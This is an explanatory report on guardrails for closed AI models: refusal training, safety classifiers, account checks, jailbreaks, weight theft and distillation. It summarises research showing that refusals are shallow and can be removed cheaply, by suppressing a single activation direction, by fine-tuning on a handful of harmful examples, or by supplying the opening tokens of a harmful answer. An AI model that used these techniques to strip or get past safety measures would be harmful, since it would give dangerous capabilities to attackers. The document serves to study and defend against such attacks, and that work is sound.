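# Guardrails on closed AI models: the evidence on jailbreaks, theft of model weights and replication by other labs

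## What guardrails on a closed model are, and what "shallow" means

A closed AI model is one that its developer keeps on its own servers, so other people can only send it requests. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-6 are all closed models. The strongest can find unknown flaws in software and help a biologist work out why an experiment failed, and both abilities would also help someone planning an attack. Developers therefore add guardrails, which are measures meant to stop a deployed model from helping with harmful tasks. The companies' documents usually call these safeguards or mitigations.

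Critics often call guardrails shallow. The word can refer to at least three claims, which rest on different evidence and call for different remedies. People who argue about whether guardrails are shallow often have different claims in mind. To distinguish the claims, readers need some background on how developers make a model and how they try to keep it from giving customers harmful answers.

### Where abilities and manners come from

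A language model is a large neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection between units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as exposing the network to examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing hardware can run and alter the model.

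Most of a model's broad knowledge comes from pretraining. The developer trains a network on billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. For text, the task is to predict what comes next. A network that gets good at predicting chemistry papers also learns a good deal of chemistry, including parts that the developer might prefer it not to learn. The resulting base model has broad knowledge, but it may fail to follow an instruction or may follow a harmful one.

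Later training shapes how a model responds to requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, lists the usual methods. Developers write example answers, including some refusals, and train the model to imitate them. They ask people which of two answers is better and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. They also use AI systems to grade answers against a written set of principles. Refusal training is the part that teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

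It is a simplification to say that models gain their abilities first and learn how to behave later, because developers now also use later training to make models better at mathematics and programming. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress to this later training. But refusal training gives a model the habit of declining requests for knowledge it already has.

### What a customer can see

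Most businesses use a closed model through an API, which lets their programs send requests and receive answers. Some developers also let customers train a model further on their own examples, but the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. By contrast, anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and do as they like with them.

An API customer sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. The weights are hidden, and so are the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. Much of the guardrail system is hidden too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July 2026, reports that before release OpenAI let outside testers see in real time how its classifiers had labelled each message, along with the written reasoning of the monitor that makes the final decision.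 The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also received the exact wording of the policy. An ordinary attacker has none of this information and has to guess from refusals which layer blocked the request.

Users usually see at least a refusal, from which they can guess at the guardrail behind it. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over the request, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A guardrail can also work without notifying the user. At launch, Anthropic planned to subtly lower the quality of Fable 5's answers when a prompt seemed aimed at developing rival frontier models, Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The plan drew an outcry, and within two days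 Anthropic had changed its published description of that safeguard.

### One request, layer by layer

OpenAI restricts some of the help GPT-5.6 gives because the same advice could serve a vaccine laboratory or someone trying to make a weapon. OpenAI gives the example of a customer who asks for help with a respiratory virus experiment that keeps going wrong.

What the model will answer depends first on the account making the request, and then on the content. A research organisation that OpenAI has vetted may have access to answers that the general public does not get. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a stricter setting for GPT-6 Astra, the successor released in September 2026, under which the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Many requests arrive through another firm's product. That firm can attach an identifier to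 each of its users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

A safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system, then checks the request. GPT-5.6 has two tiers of classifiers. A fast one checks only the topic and sends anything that touches on biology, chemistry or hacking to a slower model, which compares the content with a list of threats and blocks what falls in the high-risk part. The developer chooses how cautiously to set such a system, and a cautious setting also blocks some honest biologists.

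The model has also been trained to refuse, so it may decline the request outright or answer only in general terms. OpenAI trains this layer separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. If both had learned from the same examples, a phrasing that got past one would be more likely to get past the other.

If the model begins to answer, the checks continue. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, another kind of classifier monitors the activations for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. When it finds one, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a further check runs, then either blocks the answer or lets it resume. The two-tier system covers answers as well as requests, so an innocent-looking question can pass the input check and its answer can still fail the output check.

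The last layer works after the conversation is over. Some misuse is visible only across many exchanges. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. The company may warn the user or close the account. This review needs records, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

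Anthropic lists much the same layers for Fable 5: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. Neither company expects any single layer to be enough on its own. The location of each layer matters for the question of depth. Refusal training is in the weights, so a copy of the weights includes it. The copy does not include the account checks, classifiers or later review, which are part of the service the company runs around the model.

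### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is any way of prompting a model that gets past its guardrails. The user might reword a harmful request, break it into harmless-looking parts or set it in a misleading context. In a layered system, a prompt that gets past the refusal training may still fail because a classifier can catch the answer. So a claim that someone has jailbroken a model can mean that they got past the refusal training alone or past the whole system. OpenAI, for instance, runs some jailbreak tests on the bare model, without the full production guardrails, and others on the whole system. The bare model can score poorly even if the complete service is hard to jailbreak.

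Most jailbreaks are narrow and release one particular behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a whole area, such as biology or hacking. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing guardrails with most of the frontier developers, Davies compares it to a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information, rather than a single bad answer. Testers set different thresholds, so their counts of universal jailbreaks are not directly comparable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. OpenAI first applied a looser rule to the attacks its outside testers found, requiring harmful output on several examples, and then tried the candidates on longer tasks.

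Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI estimates that real help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new trick for each exchange works more slowly, gets worse results and is more likely to lose the account. A universal jailbreak avoids most of these problems. This argument is good for long projects but weaker where a single answer would do the damage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, share the concern about universal jailbreaks but consider more limited ones dangerous too when they target a high-risk domain.

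### Three senses of "shallow"

Calling guardrails "shallow" sometimes means that refusal training changes little of the model. This claim about mechanism is true if the change that turns a compliant model into a refusing one is small, or is confined to a few parts of the network or a few points in the answer. Researchers can test it on models whose weights they have. It applies only to refusal training, because a classifier is a separate system and has to be judged separately.

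Another criticism is that a model trained to refuse a task keeps the ability to do it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that current safety training methods "modify surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities". Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model and differ only in their guardrails. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, and described it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic, the public version, Fable 5, offers no such unique offensive capability, but the ability is still present in the underlying model.

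Even refusal training that changed weights throughout the network could leave the model's knowledge of virology intact. Removing the ability takes another kind of measure, such as filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data or training the model afterwards to unlearn it. The Frontier Model Forum describes drawbacks to both. Much of the material that would help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines or defend networks. A model may reconstruct the filtered information from harmless sources that remain, and a little further training can bring back what it has supposedly unlearned. For these reasons, developers rely more heavily on controls around the deployed model.

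The remaining sense of "shallow" concerns other companies' models. A guardrail covers only one company's service, and the same ability may be available elsewhere. FAR.AI argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others, so public safety depends heavily on the capable models with the weakest guardrails. On this view, even a perfect guardrail is shallow if a comparable model will answer the same request. Guardrails therefore matter most while a single developer is ahead, and they become less valuable as others catch up.

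These claims are easy to confuse. If someone who holds a model's weights can easily remove its refusals, that is good evidence that the training changed little and that the ability was there all along. But it is poor evidence that a customer with only API access can get at the ability, because that customer cannot change the weights and must also get past the classifiers. Deployed guardrails could therefore be very hard to break even on a model that is shallow in every sense above.

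### Three ways an ability escapes

A developer can lose control of a model's ability in three ways: someone jailbreaks the deployed model, someone steals or copies it, or another lab builds an equally capable one.

A jailbreak gets the user answers that the model is meant to refuse, without giving them the model itself. The user needs no special hardware and can use a frontier model directly, sometimes with little loss of quality. But every request still runs on the developer's servers, under an account that the developer can monitor and close. The developer can usually block a jailbreak method after learning of it, and the user then has to find another.

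Copying a model gives an attacker far more than jailbreaking it, and the most complete copy comes from stealing the weights. Someone who gets the weights out of the developer's systems, which is called exfiltration, has the entire model permanently. The developer's classifiers, account checks and log reviews no longer apply. Only the refusal training remains, and the thief can train it away. Bengio and colleagues compare the result to the release of an open-weight model, potentially without any of the mitigations a responsible developer would apply. The thief still needs the hardware and skill to run a very large model.

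Someone without access to a model's weights can still make a less complete copy through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. The new model gains some of the original's abilities, though not necessarily all of them. The copier has the new model's weights and decides which guardrails it will have.

Finally, another lab can build an equally capable model with its own data and chips. The first developer's guardrails don't apply to that model. The second lab may sell access behind guardrails that are equally strict or much looser, or it may publish the weights, which it cannot then recall. Few organisations can develop a leading system from scratch, because doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but once one of them publishes its weights, everyone else can avoid that expense.

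Jailbreaking a model and copying it both depend on the model having the ability that its refusals block. If the developer had managed to keep that ability out of the weights, neither would yield much. A lab that builds the ability from scratch does not need the original model.

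## Why refusal training changes so little of the model

Since 2023, several research groups have found that refusal training usually changed very little of the models they could examine. Most of their evidence comes from open-weight models.

### Two reasons refusals fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early explanation of why jailbreaks work and proposed two causes. One is competing objectives: developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. A user can phrase a request so that a refusal would break an instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text so far. The model then sometimes complies despite its safety training.

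The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can understand requests in forms that its safety training never included. It may competently answer a request in one of these forms that it would refuse in plain English.

Wei and colleagues built jailbreaks from these two ideas and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both among the leading models in spring 2023. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from the companies' own red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break a model's defences. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude with none. The most effective method for each model raised compliance to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude, and at least one method worked for every request. The researchers also tested 317 requests that they had not seen while designing the attacks, and at least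 one of the top three methods worked for 96% of them on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, however inaccurate.

Claude v1.3 shows how narrowly safety training can generalise. Anthropic appears to have trained it specifically against harmful role-play. Every role-play jailbreak in the test failed, and the model even refused a harmless request written in the same style, but other kinds of jailbreak still worked.

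Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve either mismatched generalisation or competing objectives. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, could not read requests written in one particular text encoding. GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third of the harmful ones, so its greater ability created a new weakness. Competing objectives are part of the training formula, because the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, penalises a model for moving far from its pretrained version. The researchers could confirm these explanations only indirectly because they had no access to the weights. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports newer evidence for mismatched generalisation, from tests that combined techniques a model could resist one at a time.

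### A few tokens deep

If training penalises change, it matters where in an answer the permitted change goes. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared these probabilities before and after safety training. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. At each position $k$ in an answer they calculated how far the two versions of the model disagreed about the next token:

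$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the harmful answer, and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. $\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})$ is the probability the safety-trained model gives to $v$ as the next token, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the same for the pretrained base model. The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The result, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. For example, if there were only two possible tokens, and the base model gave them 10% and 90% while the safety-trained model gave them 90% and 10%,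 the divergence would be about 1.76.

The researchers tested small models from two families, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. In both, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was well under way, the safety-trained model predicted the rest of it much as the base model did.

The opening matters so much because refusals nearly always begin in the same way. The chat version of Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests. Qi and colleagues also had the base model continue from the first words of a refusal. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without those words and to between 2.1% and 16.4% with them, depending on the wording. The model had already learned in pretraining that people who begin by declining don't usually go on to help, so safety training can score well just by making a few opening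 words more likely.

The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability that a model gives a particular answer is the probability that it produces the answer's first token multiplied by the probability that it then produces the rest. Training can bring this product to zero by reducing the first probability alone. In the extreme case, the second probability stays at 1, and anyone who gets the model to produce the first token gets the whole answer.

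Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to stop a harmful answer once it has started. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then stop. When developers instead grade the model's own answers, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so it is hardly ever penalised for finishing one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to token-by-token writing, in which each new token has to fit the ones before it. On that account, an answer that turns harmful later will also tend to stay harmful, so the weakness extends beyond the opening.

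### Training refusals to go deeper

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by training on what they called safety recovery examples, in which an answer starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal. They did not have Meta's training process, so they took the finished Llama 2 chat model and trained it further on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. In half of the cases the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text, and in the rest it came at the start. The divergence at later positions was much higher than before this training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered under several kinds of attack.

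| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling settings varied | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little usefulness, with its win rate against a reference model on ordinary tasks falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Deeper training helped least against computer-optimised text, and Qi and colleagues warned that attackers might adapt to it. Still, it reduced all of these failures, which is good evidence that shallowness contributes to them.

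*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a method that trains a model in stages, and measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. The measure is the logarithm of the token's probability without safety training minus the logarithm with it. Over positions 20 to 100, suppression averaged 3.3 under the baseline training and 9.0 under the staged method. If these are natural logarithms, the baseline training made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and the staged method made it about 8,000 times less likely. Even the baseline training therefore had some effect well into the answer.

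Another approach has the model reason about whether to help before it answers. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request and then a decision, which controls the answer that follows. The trained and untrained models differ throughout the assessment, differ most around the decision, and then converge. So the method still leaves most of the answer unchanged, but it replaces a stock refusal phrase with a judgement about the request. That should make the opening words a much less useful target for attackers. The model's knowledge remains intact, however, so an attacker who can corrupt the judgement could still reach it.

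Some evidence suggests that models have the information they need to refuse partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined activations during harmful answers and found that the internal signs of harm became clearer as the answer went on. These signs appeared mainly when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and hardly at all in the answer's own tokens. Reinserting the markers can restore refusal at any point in the answer. This suggests that models often detect that an answer is harmful while generating it, but that ordinary training does too little to make them refuse when they do.

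### A small part of the network

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the internal activations of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion weights, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A model's activations at each token form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers took the difference between the average point for harmful requests and the average point for harmless ones, which gave them a direction in that space. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers suppressed this one direction, and began refusing harmless requests when they strengthened it. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous.

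Removing refusals this way did little damage to the models' other abilities. The modified Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% for the original, and 90.8% on school mathematics, compared with 91.2%. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The researchers estimated that modifying a 70B model cost less than five dollars in computing.

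However, the modified Llama 2 70B complied with only 4.4% of harmful requests when Meta's default safety instructions were present, compared with 62.9% when they were not. Someone who steals the weights can leave those instructions out, so they don't prevent misuse of a stolen model, but the result suggests that refusal in that model did not depend on one mechanism alone.

Later researchers have disputed the claim that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this literature, one group found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal, and another found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, but strengthening any of them produced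 much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and that any of several directions works about equally well. Even five directions at once did not reliably control refusals in general contexts. So Arditi and colleagues' title oversimplifies how models represent refusal, but their practical finding about safety refusals has held up quite well.

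*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a similar finding, that as few as 5% of neurons account for over 90% of the causal effect on safety behaviour.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts that this evidence fits the shallow view in selected models and settings. But it adds that finding a local mechanism for refusal does not show that safety as a whole is an appended filter, or that training after pretraining changes only style. This seems right, because much of that training now teaches mathematics and programming, and no one thinks that a few opening words explain those gains.

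*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared four current open-weight models (Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2) with their predecessors and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder. There is less public evidence about current closed models. The KL comparison requires a model's full probabilities before and after safety training, and the search for a refusal direction requires its activations. Outsiders have neither for Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini. These models probably share the weakness to some extent, because their developers use related methods, but no outsider has measured how deep their refusals go.

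### How little retraining it takes

The most direct evidence from a closed model is now three years old. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through an OpenAI service that let customers train the model further on their own examples. Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of the model's answers to test requests received the most harmful grade. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, 88.8% did. For the open Llama 2 7B chat model, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with a hundred.

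The test requests did not overlap with the ten training examples, so ten examples were enough to undo refusals in general. So few examples can hardly have taught the model how to help with 11 categories of harm, which means the knowledge must already have been in the model.

Customers could also weaken refusals by accident. One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. This makes it hard to protect a fine-tuning service by screening the data that customers upload. Mixing refusals into the training data helped more. Adding a hundred refusals to a hundred harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still far above its rate before fine-tuning. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing, and OpenAI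 may have changed its defences since.

Qi and colleagues (2024) connected this fragility to the first few tokens of an answer. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on a hundred harmful examples and tracked it after each update of the weights. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the start of the answer, where its refusals were.

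The researchers then changed the fine-tuning objective to strongly limit changes to the first five tokens while leaving later ones fairly free. Harmful fine-tuning raised attack success to 88.9% under the standard objective but only 4.6% under the new one. Harmless fine-tuning remained about as useful on two of three tasks, but the Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4%, down from 41.7% under the standard objective. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers can impose an objective like this, but someone who has stolen or downloaded the weights can choose their own, so the method doesn't stop them.

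### Can prompts always undo training?

The experiments so far leave open whether better training could make a model safe against every prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argued that it could not, as long as some chance of the bad behaviour remains. They describe a model's output as a mixture of two sources:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_{-} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_{+}$$

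Here $\mathbb{P}_{-}$ produces badly behaved text, $\mathbb{P}_{+}$ produces well-behaved text, and $\alpha$ is the share of the bad source before anyone has prompted the model. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem assumes that the bad source's average score is never above some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable, with an average KL divergence of more than $\beta$ for each new sentence. Then for any small number $\epsilon$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and its length in sentences is

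$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The reasoning is similar to updating a belief on evidence. Each sentence of the prompt that is more typical of the bad source makes it more probable that the whole text comes from that source, and the model continues the text accordingly. Since $\alpha$ appears only inside a logarithm, reducing it adds little to the length of the prompt. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.1, those values give a prompt of one to seven sentences. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer would add less than a sentence and a half.

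The theorem's assumptions limit what it shows about real models. Treating a model as a mixture assumes very little, because any distribution can be split into two parts. The other conditions are more demanding, including that the bad source must keep behaving badly after every possible prompt. Recovery training counters this by teaching a model to refuse after harmful text, and a model that always did so would not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. No one knows how close a real model could come to that.

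The experiments don't settle the matter, because no one can extract the two sources from a real model. As substitutes, Wolf and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 2 13B for the good source and a copy fine-tuned to behave badly for the bad one. The chat model's behaviour shifted after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. But they tested attitudes, such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, which a model can express without special knowledge. A model that is willing to help build a weapon is less dangerous if it doesn't know how to build one.

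The theorem also concerns a model on its own, without a safety classifier that might block prompts, and it allows prompts as long as the formula requires. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory act as a guardrail. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) addresses a different problem, the best result any training method could achieve from a given base model and a given way of scoring its answers. Wolf and colleagues' argument is strongest as a warning about training that makes a behaviour rare without eliminating it. That is a reason to consider keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

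### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering the pretraining data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the full data and some without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents by searching for listed terms. A less strict version, used for part of the training, ran the flagged documents through a small classifier so that harmless ones could be kept. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about potentially dangerous biology, with no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects.

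The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. One of the best of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on harmful topics. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but made no difference to the filtered models.

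The filtered models still made good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defences held up when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage may not need much help from the model. That is reassuring for isolated facts, but less so if a capable model could combine many published papers into a working plan.

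Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the harmless parts of a text. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered data would have needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing to match the token-filtered model on medical text, and about one-thirtieth to match a model trained with whole documents filtered out. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because larger models might have been better at filling the gaps. In these tests, the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones, despite a concern that a model must know about a danger to refuse requests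 about it.

Both studies used models far smaller than current commercial ones, and both measured stand-ins for dangerous ability. Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes limiting the damage from these mistakes by directing unwanted knowledge into designated weights, which the developer can then remove. In tests on a model trained on Wikipedia, this method removed biology knowledge while preserving other knowledge with a better trade-off than filtering. Developers of specialised biological models already rely on filtering. The makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms from its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether findings from language models apply to biological models.

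Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. Some of the danger in biology comes from specialised facts that most customers never need. Finding flaws in software depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, and no company will remove that from a model it sells to programmers.

The weakness with supplied information could even be useful for a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory would get full answers, while someone who jailbroke the public service would reach a model that had never learned the material. A thief who took the weights would also need the database to get that material.

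## Filters, account checks and restricted access

Retraining can strip out a model's refusals, and data filtering can't remove hacking skill from a model sold to programmers. So developers of closed models also rely on protections that run on their own servers, where customers can't alter them. Some screen each exchange, while others depend on who the customer is and how the account has been used.

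### How a safety classifier works

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a classifier system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built its first version. The team first wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifiers should allow and block. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A version of Claude without safety training then wrote examples of both allowed and blocked requests and answers. The team translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the same content in many forms. Refusal training often fails because it lacks this variety. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

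The system had two classifiers. One read the whole request before the model answered. The other read the answer as the model wrote it and, after every token, estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful:

$$s_k = p(\text{harmful} \mid t_1, \dots, t_k)$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_k$ are the first $k$ tokens of the answer. The system stops the answer at the first token where the score $s_k$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which the developer chooses. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, an answer that scores 0.1, then 0.3, then 0.85 stops at the third token. The company can't take back text that the user has already seen, so the score has to rise before the harmful details appear. In one test, a bug in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and Anthropic at first mistook the result for a universal jailbreak.

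A block can end the answer, as it did in this first system. When Fable 5 instead switches to a weaker model, an honest user still gets some help, while an attacker gets less than Fable 5 could give. Anthropic at first meant to keep its safeguards against building rival models invisible, so an honest user caught by mistake would have had no way to know. According to the announcement that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, these safeguards would have made Fable 5 itself less effective in about 0.03% of traffic, rather than switching models.

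### False alarms when attackers are rare

When harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a company receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would block 990 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

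| Requests in a day (hypothetical) | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful | 990 | 10 |
| 99,999,000 harmless | 99,999 | 99,899,001 |

The classifier misses 10 harmful requests and blocks about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one block in a hundred is correct, because harmless requests are far more common. A company that closed accounts after a single block would therefore punish honest customers about 99% of the time. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

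The company can reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other kind. If a lower threshold caught 99.9% of the harmful requests but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, the company would stop nine more harmful requests a day and block about 900,000 more harmless ones. That would be absurd for most kinds of misuse, but it might be reasonable if one of the nine could help someone start an epidemic.

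### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls these requests a safety margin. For Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin allows for ordinary mistakes and gives some protection against jailbreaks. A trick that makes a request look slightly safer than it is may only get the user answers to requests in the margin, which are unlikely to do harm. Getting help with a real attack would take a much stronger jailbreak.

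According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it had concluded that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmful and useful work in biology can look very similar. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

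In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, retrained the classifier and narrowed the margin. In its tests, biology requests fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often. Better training can reduce false alarms without letting more harmful requests through, but a narrower margin leaves less room for error. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful research and dual-use research, which could serve good or harmful ends. But the announcement doesn't include the rate of missed harmful requests, so it is hard to judge how much protection the company gave up. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

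A classifier can block fewer requests because the developer has relaxed its policy, even if the classifier is no more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per coding session from the hacking safeguards, partly because the company now lets the public model look for software vulnerabilities. It still redirects requests to write exploits for them. By contrast, a Fable 5 classifier flagged more harmless coding work after Anthropic retrained it in June 2026 to block one reported bypass.

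### Two generations of classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested their first prototype with a public bounty programme. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it useless as a product.

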